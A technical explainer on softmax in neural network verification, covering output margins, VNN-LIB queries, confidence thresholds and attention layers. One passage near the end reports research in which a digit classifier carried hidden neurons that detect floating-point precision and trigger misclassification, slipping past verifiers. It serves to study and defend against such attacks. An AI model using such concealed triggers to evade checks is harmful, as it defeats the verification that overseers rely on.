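# Handling softmax in neural network verification, at the output and inside attention

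## Softmax, attention and the verification question

Softmax turns a list of real numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Neural networks use it in two places. A classifier applies it after its last layer to report probabilities. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, applies it inside every attention layer to set how much each part of the input contributes to each other part.

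Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) name adversarial perturbations among the weaknesses that drew researchers to the subject. These are changes to an input, too small for a person to see, that make a network answer wrongly. The first verification methods dealt almost exclusively with piecewise-linear networks, which compute functions made of finitely many linear pieces. Those methods cannot exactly represent the exponential or the division in softmax.

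### Logits and softmax

A classifier with n classes first computes one real number for each class, its logit. Softmax then converts the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) means e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power z. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their total is about 11.107, and the probabilities are about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Under softmax, the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability. That probability, here 0.665, is the network's confidence in the class.

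In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) classifies softmax as a global activation function because each output depends on every input. For example, if the third logit rises from 0 to 1 while the first stays at 2, the first probability drops from 0.665 to 0.576.

Adding the same constant c to every logit changes nothing. Each exponential picks up the factor exp(c), the total picks up the same factor, and the two cancel, so (102, 101, 100) gives exactly the probabilities of (2, 1, 0). Only the differences between logits matter. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(zᵢ) makes this visible:

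pᵢ = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all other classes j)

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this second form, which is also numerically safer. A margin is the logit of one class minus the logit of another. With two classes, softmax depends only on a single margin m and reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 1 gives a confidence of about 0.731, whatever the two logits are.

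### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The goal is to determine whether every input in the set produces an output that satisfies the condition.

For example, a network might receive a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and label it "cat". If each number can move up or down by at most ε, the input set is a box with 3,072 dimensions, centred on the original image. A typical ε might be 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The condition is that the "cat" logit stays above the logit of every other class. If the verifier proves it, no change within ε to any combination of pixels can alter the label. Testing cannot establish this, because even if each number could take only its lowest or highest value, the box would contain 2³⁰⁷² images, a figure with 925 digits.

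In practice, verifiers search for a failure. Isac and colleagues define the problem as deciding whether there are an input x and an output y such that the network maps x to y and a given property of x and y holds. When the property describes bad behaviour, any such pair is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves safety. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses the same convention. For the cat image with ten possible classes, the specification would describe nine ways to fail, one for each class that might overtake "cat".

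The competition also has to account for rounding. Many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so two tools could return opposite answers and both count as right. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the specification by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it cannot be used to refute another tool's proof. Results very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer evaluates the network.

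### Why ReLU has an exact encoding and softmax does not

The most common piecewise-linear activation is ReLU, which returns its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose earlier calculations show that z lies between −1 and 3. To describe the output y exactly, introduce a variable b that may only be 0 or 1, and require:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 3b,  y ≤ z + (1 − b)

If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires that z is not negative. If b is 0, the first and third force y to equal 0, and the second requires that z is not positive. These cases match the two branches of ReLU exactly. One such variable for each ReLU, together with linear equations for the layers between them, describes the entire network. Bollig shows by a similar case split that queries of this kind on ReLU networks are decidable, and that the problem is NP-complete, so no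 known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A network with m ReLUs has up to 2ᵐ combinations of branches, and a good solver rules out most of them early.

Linear constraints with finitely many yes/no variables cannot represent softmax exactly. Once every yes/no variable has a value, the constraints can describe only a flat-sided region, so together they describe finitely many such regions. The graph of the sigmoid, the simplest case of softmax, is a curve with no straight segments, so adding regions can improve the approximation, but no finite number reproduces the curve.

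Whatever the encoding, it is unknown whether any algorithm can settle every query about networks that may contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential. Whether there is one is Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s. Their theorem does not include softmax, but one can write a softmax layer in Tarski's language by requiring that each output pᵢ times the sum of the exponentials equals exp(zᵢ). An algorithm that solved Tarski's problem would therefore also settle queries about networks with softmax.

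In practice, the situation is less bleak than that suggests. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier result that computing the range of a network's output to within a small fixed error is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Most work on softmax accepts such an error and tries to ensure that it never leads to a false claim that a property holds.

### Kinds of verifier

A verifier is sound if its answers are always correct. SobolBox, an entry in VNN-COMP 2026, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports a property as proven when the estimate excludes a violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. The methods below can all give sound answers if the implementation handles rounding correctly.

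**Complete and incomplete verifiers.** A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a true counterexample. An incomplete one may also return "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, is incomplete. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with computed bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither works.

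A **relaxation** replaces the true set of behaviours with a simpler set that contains it. For the ReLU above, a standard choice keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and adds the line y ≤ 0.75(z + 1), which removes the need for the variable b. Any property proved for the larger set also holds for the network. But the larger set includes behaviour that never occurs, such as an output of 0.75 when z is 0, so a property that is true of the network may fail on it.

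**Bound propagation** bounds each activation with one linear function below it and another above it, then combines these bounds layer by layer into linear bounds on the output in terms of the input. Their worst case over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. CROWN, the standard version, runs fast on graphics processors.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, repeating until all of them are settled. Splitting the example at z = 0 makes the ReLU linear on both sides, so the relaxation error at that neuron disappears. Splitting the input range of an exponential only reduces the error, because the function is still curved on each part. The search can still succeed if the property holds with some margin.

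**Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP)** optimizes a linear quantity over real and integer variables under linear constraints. The four ReLU constraints above fit this form, so a solver can find the exact worst case of a piecewise-linear network if the network is small enough.

**Mixed-integer quadratically constrained programming (MIQCP)** allows products of two variables in the constraints, which makes it more expressive than MILP and usually much slower. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) cites earlier work that replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative, and then expresses the robustness of a certain kind of transformer as an MIQCP.

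Leading tools use several of these methods together. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and adds a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

### One attention head

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ, one for each word fragment or image patch. An attention head updates the vector at one position, i, by mixing in information from the others. It has three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and proceeds as follows:

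- The query comes from position i: q = W_Q xᵢ.
- Every position j supplies a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
- The score of position j is the scaled dot product sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of the key vector.
- Softmax turns the scores into attention weights: (a₁, …, aₙ) = softmax(s₁, …, sₙ).
- The output is the weighted sum of the values: a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are the 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 computed earlier. If their values are the single numbers 10, 0 and −10, the head outputs about 5.75. Real heads are larger. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) includes experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, vectors of length 768 and keys of length 64.

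All of this is simple arithmetic for a single known input, but a verifier has to propagate a whole set of inputs through the head, and three of the operations then become difficult.

The attention score multiplies the query q at position i by the key kⱼ at position j. If the perturbation reaches both positions, q and kⱼ both vary and the score is bilinear in them. Even when q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1, their product forms a saddle, which curves upward in the direction where both rise together and downward in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so linear constraints cannot describe it exactly. When the query is fixed, the score of each other position is a linear function of that position's vector, and linear constraints can describe it exactly.

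Softmax exponentiates the attention scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Changing one score changes every attention weight, so a verifier that treats the weights separately ignores how they depend on each other.

Multiplying the attention weights by the values gives a second bilinear term, since the weights vary with the scores and the values vary with the input vectors. Both factors depend on the same perturbed inputs.

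An MIQCP can express the two products exactly because it allows one variable to multiply another, but it has no constraint for an exponential. This is why the work mentioned above replaces softmax with sparsemax. However a verifier treats softmax, it must also handle the other nonlinear parts of a complete transformer, such as layer normalization, which divides each vector by a measure of its spread.

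Researchers disagree about which part of attention makes transformers hard to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which proposes tighter bounds on attention, identifies softmax as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than other networks, whereas Ataei attributes the computational hardness to the bilinear scores.

### Two places, two questions

When softmax is the last operation in a classifier, it matters for verification only if the query sets a condition on the probabilities themselves, such as "the confidence stays above 0.9". A condition on the predicted class depends only on the order of the logits. Wei and colleagues observed in 2023 that most verification work had addressed properties of the logits, and that formal reasoning about softmax outputs remained under-explored.

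Inside attention, the softmax weights multiply the values, and the result feeds every later layer, so the weights' exact sizes matter whatever property the verifier is checking. *Vertex-Softmax* considers a verifier that has already computed an interval for each score and must find the smallest value that a given weighted sum of the attention weights can take as the scores range over those intervals. The question here is how close to that minimum a verifier can get with a practical amount of computation, or whether the network's designer should choose a different function.

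## Dropping the output softmax when only the predicted class matters

A verifier can leave out the output softmax when the property concerns only which class wins. To see why, write S for the sum exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K), where K is the number of classes. Since pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S, taking natural logarithms gives ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln S. The term ln S is the same for every class, so subtracting the equation for class j removes it:

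ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, pᵢ exceeds pⱼ exactly when zᵢ exceeds zⱼ, and the probabilities tie exactly when the logits tie. This holds for every pair of classes, so softmax preserves the whole ranking. In *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, a tutorial on building trained networks into optimization models, Fang and Serra (2026) give the same reason for dropping the softmax layer: its largest inputs correspond to its largest outputs.

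The proof needs only to compare two classes at the same input, and softmax never reverses their order. People sometimes express this by calling softmax "monotone", which is too loose. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ if the other logits stay fixed, but a change to the network's input usually moves all of them, and, as Wei and colleagues note, pᵢ strictly decreases as any difference zⱼ − zᵢ grows. For example, if the logits change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0), the first logit rises but its probability falls from 0.665 to 0.488. A lower bound on one logit therefore gives no lower bound on its probability.

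### From softmax to margins

Suppose a classifier should predict class c on every input in the set. After someone deletes the softmax, the network ends with its last linear layer, z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations entering that layer. Class c wins outright if all K − 1 of its margins are positive:

z_c − zⱼ > 0 for every class j other than c

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) collects these margins in a vector and tests whether the smallest value any of them can take is positive. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reverses the sign and maximizes a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on that maximum, and a negative bound proves the property.

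Each margin is also a linear function of h. If w_c and wⱼ are the rows of W for the two classes, then

z_c − zⱼ = (w_c − wⱼ) · h + (b_c − bⱼ)

The last layer can therefore compute the margins directly, with rows w_c − wⱼ and constants b_c − bⱼ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead appends a separate linear layer that does the subtraction. Two consecutive linear layers can be combined into one, so both constructions compute the same function, and neither adds anything a verifier must approximate.

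Subtracting the outputs before bounding them can give a tighter bound on the margin. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network computes z₁ = 2h + 1 and z₂ = 2h from a single activation h between 0 and 1. Separately, z₁ ranges over [1, 3] and z₂ over [0, 2], so a verifier that keeps only these intervals has to allow for z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, a margin of −1. No input produces that pair, because the first value requires h = 0 and the second requires h = 1. In the folded layer, the coefficient of h is 2 − 2 = 0 and the constant is 1 − 0 = 1, so the margin is 1 for every h, which immediately proves that the network always predicts the first class.

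A MILP verifier captures the dependence between the two logits even without folding, because its constraints express both through the same variable h. Interval methods lose this dependence when they bound the logits separately. Bound propagation preserves the dependence if it starts from the difference of the two rows and works backwards through the network.

The K − 1 margins may reach their lowest values at different inputs, so the verifier can treat them as separate problems. A classifier with 100 classes has 99 margins. If the first bounds settle 97 of them, the verifier needs branch and bound only for the other two.

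### Writing the negated property in VNN-LIB

VNN-COMP uses the VNN-LIB file format for its properties. The competition's files describe counterexamples, so they contain the negation of the desired property. The negation of "all margins are positive" is "at least one margin is zero or negative", a list of conditions joined by "or".

To show this with more than one rival, give the example a third class with logit z₃ = h. The first class should win for every h between 0 and 1. In the notation of Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, after an opening line that gives the version, the query reads:

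```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Indices start at zero, so Y[0] is the logit of the first class. All the assertions must hold together, so a solution is an input between 0 and 1 at which the second or third logit is at least as large as the first. The margins are 1 and h + 1, so no such input exists. The correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds. "Sat" would mean the verifier had found a counterexample.

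Under the competition's rule, a verifier given the assertion Y_0 ≥ Y_1 must search for an input where Y_0 ≥ Y_1. *TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about software for loading these files, gives an example with the same assertion but explains it as the property to prove. Anyone who wrote a robustness query on the blog's reading would take "sat" to mean that the network is robust, when it shows only that the network gets at least one input right.

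Roy and colleagues introduced the "real" type used in the declarations so that authors can explicitly allow a verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, accepting that the result may be unsound for the floating-point program that actually runs. An author who wants a result that applies to that program declares a type such as float32 instead.

### Top-k sets, allowed labels and temperature

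Softmax preserves the whole ranking of classes, so the argument also applies beyond the top class. Many applications show a user the k most likely classes, and a natural requirement is that the correct class c stays among them. This holds if, at every input, fewer than k other classes have a logit at least as large as c's.

A counterexample needs k rival classes that all score at least as high as class c on the same input. The full negated property has one alternative for each group of k rivals. With ten classes and k = 2 there are 36 groups, but with 1,000 classes and k = 5 there are about 8.2 trillion. A faster method bounds the margin between class c and each rival once, then counts the rivals that the verifier cannot prove score below class c. If the count is below k, no counterexample exists. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes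 this kind of count for defences against attacks that alter one patch of an image, with the count repeated for every region the patch might cover.

The count can fail to prove a property that is true. Suppose class c has a constant logit of 0.6, and its rivals have logits h and 1 − h, with h between 0 and 1. The first rival overtakes c when h is above 0.6, and the second when h is below 0.4. They never both overtake c at the same h, so c always stays in the top two, but the count is 2, which is too high to prove it. Splitting the range at h = 0.5 fixes this, because only one rival can overtake c on each half, so the count drops to 1.

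A different requirement is that the entire top-k set stay the same. Every class in the set must then beat every class outside it. With K classes, this takes k(K − k) margins, which is 16 for ten classes and k = 2, or 4,975 for 1,000 classes and k = 5. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with handwritten digits in which a small perturbation changes the network's answer from 7 to 9. Ordinary robustness fails, but the top two classes are 7 and 9 both before and after the perturbation.

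However, this requirement is no weaker than ordinary robustness. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) objects to it for this reason and proposes another definition. For example, if the logits are (5, 1, 0.99), a tiny change can swap second and third place, which changes the top-two set even though first place stays the same. For a system that shows two suggestions, the requirement on class c alone is closer to what users would notice.

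Sometimes several labels are acceptable, such as any breed of dog. If A is the set of allowed labels, the network fails when some class outside A scores at least as high as every class in A. The negated property has one alternative for each class outside A, and each alternative joins |A| comparisons with "and". Requiring one particular breed to beat all the outside classes would be stricter than necessary, because different breeds may win on different inputs.

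VNN-COMP accepts conditions of this form, an "or" over groups joined by "and". Afzal and colleagues point out that most leading verifiers work best with conditions that use only "and" or only "or". They add layers to the network that evaluate the condition and produce a single output to compare with zero. For a set of allowed labels, ReLU layers can do this exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A few such steps compute the largest allowed logit and the largest other logit, and the output is the difference between them.

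Some systems divide the logits by a fixed positive number T, called the temperature, before softmax, usually to make the probabilities match observed frequencies better. The identity becomes ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the difference, so the ranking and the proof stay the same. Using a separate temperature for each class can change the ranking. For example, dividing logits of 2 and 1.5 by temperatures of 2 and 1 gives 1 and 1.5. The verifier must then keep the division, but it can build it into the last linear layer by dividing each class's weight row and bias by that class's temperature.

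### A test for leaving softmax out

Verification can drop the output softmax if the property depends only on the ranking of one network's outputs at each input. A property depends on more than the ranking if replacing the probabilities with other numbers in the same order could change it from true to false.

The softmax can be dropped for properties that depend only on the order of the logits, such as "the predicted class is cat" or "no vehicle appears in the top three". It can't be dropped on these grounds for "the confidence stays above 0.9", because the logits (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) have the same ranking but give confidences of 0.665 and more than 0.9999. The same is true when several networks choose a class by averaging their probabilities, since the average depends on the sizes of the probabilities.

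Softmax can sometimes be dropped even when a property fails the test. For example, "cat is at least ten times as probable as dog" depends on more than the ranking, but the identity at the start of this section turns it into z_cat − z_dog ≥ ln 10 (about 2.303), which is a linear condition on one margin.

### Ties and leftover softmax nodes

Exact ties can occur in practice. If every ReLU feeding the last layer outputs 0 and that layer has no bias terms, every logit is 0. Definitions of robustness differ on whether an input counts as robust when the correct class ties for first place. Szász and colleagues require the margins to be at least zero, which allows ties, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* requires them to be above zero.

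Many argmax routines, which return the position of the largest number, break ties by choosing the first tied position. Class c then wins if its output is strictly greater than that of every class listed before it and at least equal to that of every class listed after it. Using ≥ in the negated property, as in the query above, counts every tie as a failure. This is safe however the deployed program breaks ties, though it may reject a network whose ties would all have been resolved in favor of c. Using > instead requires a tool that supports strict inequalities. Ladner and colleagues report that the parser in Agate, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, could not handle them.

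A more ordinary mistake is to leave the softmax in the exported model file. The comparison Y[1] ≥ Y[0] is still correct, because the probabilities have the same order as the logits. But some verifiers will reject the file, such as Bright, another 2026 entrant, which supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. PyRAT supports softmax, but any verifier that relaxes it may fail to prove a property that was trivial to prove from the logits. In the two-class example, bounding the logits separately gives a first probability between 0.269 and 0.953 and a second between 0.047 and 0.731. These ranges overlap, although the true values are always 0.731 and 0.269.

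The last operation in the model file shows whether the model ends in softmax. The output's name is a poor guide, since one of Roy and colleagues' own examples declares an output called "logits" that their text describes as a probability distribution. If the last operation is softmax and the file cannot change, VNN-LIB 2.0 may offer a way around it, because a specification can name an intermediate result inside the network, such as the logits, and state its conditions there. Anyone who edits the file should delete only the final softmax, since a transformer has others inside its attention layers.

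### Rounding at the output

The proof that softmax preserves order assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers computes logits of 0.000000001 and 0, which it stores as different numbers. To compute softmax, it typically subtracts the larger logit from each and takes exponentials, which gives 1 for the first class and about 0.999999999 for the second. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the second value rounds to 1 and both probabilities come out as 0.5.

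A verifier working on the logits may correctly prove that one class has the larger logit. If the deployed program takes the argmax of the probabilities, however, the probabilities tie, and the program returns the other class if that one is listed first. Such small gaps are rare between 32-bit logits of ordinary size, but lower precision makes the problem more likely. For example, if the logits are 10.001 and 10 and the program stores the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, both probabilities again become 0.5.

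Large gaps can cause ties too. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that, at limited precision, softmax stops responding to increases in the largest logit. Small probabilities can also round to zero. With logits of 200, 50 and 0, the second and third probabilities both become zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The top class is still clear, but a program that picks the top two from the probabilities has to choose second place arbitrarily, even though the logits differ by 50. Taking the argmax or the top k directly from the logits avoids all these ties and makes the program's decision rule the same as the verified one.

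The logits also contain rounding errors, which depend on the machine. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with suitable rounding, this gives 0 because the 1 is lost, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network and input can produce different logits on different machines.

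They used this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added neurons that detect the precision or order of the calculation and make the network misclassify under a chosen condition. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. None of the verifiers they tested, including versions of β-CROWN, reliably caught every backdoor. The results show that a correct proof about exact logits does not guarantee how the deployed program will behave. They do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network, because these networks were built to deceive. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already argued that a verifier must model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively to offer any guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

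Requiring a larger margin is one protection against rounding errors. If rounding changes each logit by at most η, an exact margin above 2η ensures that the computed logits have the right order. Subtracting 2η from each constant in the folded layer adds this requirement without increasing the verifier's computation. However, it is hard to find an η that holds on the deployed hardware. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to need strong assumptions about that hardware. If the order of operations is fixed and known, bound propagation can follow it step by step with the same precision and rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* suggests quantized networks as an alternative, since they can avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether.

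## Proving that a probability stays above or below a threshold

Some requirements set a limit on a probability itself. For example, a driving system might act on a "stop sign" prediction only when its confidence is at least 90%, and its designers may want proof that small changes to the image never push the confidence below that level. Neither the ranking of the classes nor the top margin (the logit of the class in question minus the largest other logit) determines the probability. The logits (2, 0, −10) and (2, 0, 0) both give the first class a top margin of 2, but its probability is about 0.88 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. It is lower in the second case because the third class takes as much probability as the second class, instead of almost none.

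### The exact condition

Let t be the class in question and τ the threshold, a number between 0 and 1. In terms of logit differences, the probability of class t is

p_t = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(zⱼ − z_t) over all other classes j)

This is at least τ exactly when the denominator is at most 1/τ. Subtracting 1 gives the condition

the sum of exp(zⱼ − z_t) over all other classes j ≤ 1/τ − 1

For a threshold of 90%, the right side is 1/9, or about 0.111. The two sets of logits above give sums of 0.135 and 0.271. Both exceed this limit, so neither set reaches 90%. A rival whose logit is 3 below z_t adds exp(−3), or about 0.050, to the sum. Two such rivals add about 0.100, which is within the limit, but three add about 0.149, which exceeds it.

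Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) used a more general condition in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They give each wrong label a penalty dⱼ, which might be small for mistaking a hamster for a mouse and large for mistaking it for a truck. The average penalty, weighted by the probabilities, must not exceed a limit ε. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator turns this into the condition that the sum of exp(zⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) over all classes is at most 0. If the penalty is 0 for class t and 1 for every other class, the average penalty is 1 − p_t, and the condition becomes p_t ≥ 1 − ε.

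### Why floors and ceilings are different problems

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each term exp(zⱼ − z_t) is a convex function of the logits, and so is their sum. The points where a convex function is at or below a constant form a convex set. Therefore, if two logit vectors each give class t a probability of at least 90%, their average does too.

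The set of logits that give class t a probability below 0.9 is not convex. For example, (0, 0, −20) and (0, −20, 0) each give the first class a probability of about 0.5, but their average, (0, −10, −10), gives it more than 0.9999.

This difference matters because a verifier searches for counterexamples. Suppose p_t must stay below a ceiling τ. The counterexamples are the logits with p_t ≥ τ, which form a convex set. If the verifier's relaxation of the network is also convex, the verifier can minimize the sum of exponentials over the relaxation. Every local minimum of this convex problem is global, so standard solvers work well. If the minimum is above 1/τ − 1, the ceiling holds.

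To prove that a probability stays above a threshold, the verifier has to find the largest value of the sum instead. The sum is convex, so on a flat-sided region it reaches its maximum at a corner, and a box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. A search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a corner where the sum is not at its largest.

This difficulty remains after splitting on ReLUs. Once the verifier has chosen a branch for every ReLU, the logits are linear functions of the input. Proving that a probability stays below a threshold is then a convex minimization, which a solver can handle to within its numerical tolerance. Proving that it stays above a threshold still requires a maximization over corners, so the verifier has to split further or replace the exponentials with simpler upper bounds. Qin and colleagues take the second approach, letting each exponential take any value between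 its curve and the chord that joins the curve's endpoints over the relevant range. This makes the problem convex, but the method is incomplete.

The convexity also depends on t being a single class. For example, a requirement might be that the first two of three classes together receive at least 90% probability. The logits (10, −10, 0) and (−10, 10, 0) both satisfy it, but their average, (0, 0, 0), gives the first two classes only 67%.

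### Two linear margins

With two classes, the sum has a single term, exp(−m), where m is the margin of class t over its rival. The exact condition is then linear:

m ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ))

For 90%, this is m ≥ ln 9, or about 2.197. The verifier can drop softmax and check the margin against that number.

With K classes, let m be the top margin. The strongest rival contributes exp(−m) to the sum, and each of the other K − 2 rivals contributes something between 0 and exp(−m). The whole sum therefore lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1)exp(−m), which gives

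1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)) ≤ p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The lower bound is exact when all the rivals tie. The probability approaches the upper bound when all but one of the rivals become negligible. Solving each side for m gives two linear conditions:

- Necessary for p_t ≥ τ: m ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ))
- Sufficient for p_t ≥ τ: m ≥ ln((K − 1)τ / (1 − τ))

For ten classes and a threshold of 90%, the confidence is below the threshold if the top margin (the largest logit minus the second largest) is below about 2.197, and above it if the margin is above about 4.394. Between these values, the top margin alone does not determine whether the confidence reaches 90%. With K classes, the width of this range is ln(K − 1), whatever the threshold.

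A sound proof that the probability stays above a threshold has to use the sufficient condition, so the verifier shows that every margin of class t is above 4.394. In the encoding that *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes, the layer that computes the margins also subtracts this amount from each, and another layer returns the smallest result. The property holds if that result has a positive lower bound.

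A sound proof that class t's probability stays below the threshold has to show that the necessary condition fails at every input, meaning that at least one rival's logit is less than 2.197 below class t's. That rival can differ from input to input, so the property joins K − 1 comparisons with "or".

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the same pair of bounds, written with the sigmoid function. They added softmax support to Marabou, a verifier based on a modified simplex algorithm, by approximating these bounds with linear pieces. If the threshold τ is fixed in advance, the sigmoid is unnecessary because it always increases with the margin, so comparing its output with τ is the same as comparing the margin with a constant. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*,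 offer a simpler linear approximation and prove that it is always more precise than the earlier one.

### What a counterexample then means

Bounding the confidence using only the top margin never makes a proof wrong, but it can produce false counterexamples. With ten classes, a verifier trying to prove that the confidence stays above 90% reports any input whose top margin is 4.394 or less as a counterexample. At a margin of 4.394, if eight of the nine rivals are negligible, the true confidence is 81/82, or about 98.8%. When the verifier tries to prove that the confidence stays below 90%, it reports any input whose top margin is at least 2.197. If all nine rivals tie at that margin, the true confidence is 50%.

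The problem grows with the number of classes, as these figures for a threshold of 90% show:

| Classes | Margin used to prove a floor | Highest true confidence of a reported failure | Margin used to prove a ceiling | Lowest true confidence of a reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.197 | 90% | 2.197 | 90% |
| 10 | 4.394 | 98.8% | 2.197 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.792 | 99.9% | 2.197 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.104 | 99.99% | 2.197 | 0.9% |

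Computing softmax on the counterexample's logits shows whether the probability actually crosses the threshold. If it does not, the correct answer is "unknown", and the verifier must keep searching or use a tighter condition.

The linear condition also fails to prove some low ceilings that hold. When τ is below 50%, ln(τ / (1 − τ)) is negative, so the condition requires a rival to score higher than class t. It therefore cannot prove a ceiling of 40% for the top class, even if ten classes are nearly tied and the top class's true probability is 11%.

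### Confidence in robustness properties

Afzal and colleagues use these two margins in a general language for properties. Its basic statements are linear inequalities on the logits and comparisons between one class's confidence and a constant, which users can combine with "and" and "or". Before verification, the method replaces each confidence comparison with a linear condition that implies it. Because the language has no "not", the converted property implies the original, so proving it also proves the original.

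They use the language to define several variants of robustness around a given image:

- **Relaxed robustness** allows a change of label if the network's confidence in the new label is below τ.
- **Strong robustness** applies to images that the network classifies with confidence of at least τ₁. The label must stay the same, and its confidence must stay above a lower threshold τ₂.
- **Smoothness** requires the confidence in the original label to stay within a fixed number of percentage points of its original value.

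In one of their examples, a network correctly labels a picture of a horse with 85.64% confidence. A perturbation of at most 16/255 changes the label to "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence, just ahead of "horse" at 20.42%. Ordinary robustness fails, but relaxed robustness with a threshold of 80% holds because the verifier proved that no perturbation of this size produces a confident mistake. In another example, a picture of a ship keeps its label while the confidence falls from 96.17% to 22.21%. This satisfies ordinary and relaxed robustness but not strong robustness.

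Relaxed robustness requires the probability of every class other than the original to stay below a threshold τ, so the verifier must check each of those classes. For τ above 50%, a counterexample to the converted property is an input at which one of them has a logit that exceeds every other logit by at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With ten classes, there are nine classes to check, and each is compared with the nine others.

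### Building the property out of ReLUs

The layers that Afzal and colleagues add to the network must express conditions that combine "and" with "or". Suppose a counterexample must satisfy both a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, where a and b are linear expressions in the logits. The sum ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is 0 exactly when both conditions hold. It is positive exactly when a > 0 or b > 0, so it can also express an "or". However, "true" is 0 for the "and" but a positive number for the "or", so the output of one cannot feed directly into the other.

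Their solution is to subtract each intermediate result from a constant before passing it on, with a small tolerance η. If η is 0.2, the layer for the "and" computes ReLU(a + 0.1) + ReLU(b + 0.1) and accepts any total up to 0.2. This accepts every case where a and b are both at most 0, but it also accepts a = 0.1 and b = −1, which it should reject. The construction therefore keeps every true counterexample but may also accept false ones. For the properties they test, a false counterexample violates each inequality by at most 2η, and they set η to 0.0001.

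Computing exact maximums and minimums with ReLUs would avoid this error, but finding the largest of k numbers by pairwise comparison takes about log₂ k layers. The sum needs one layer, and the number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the property.

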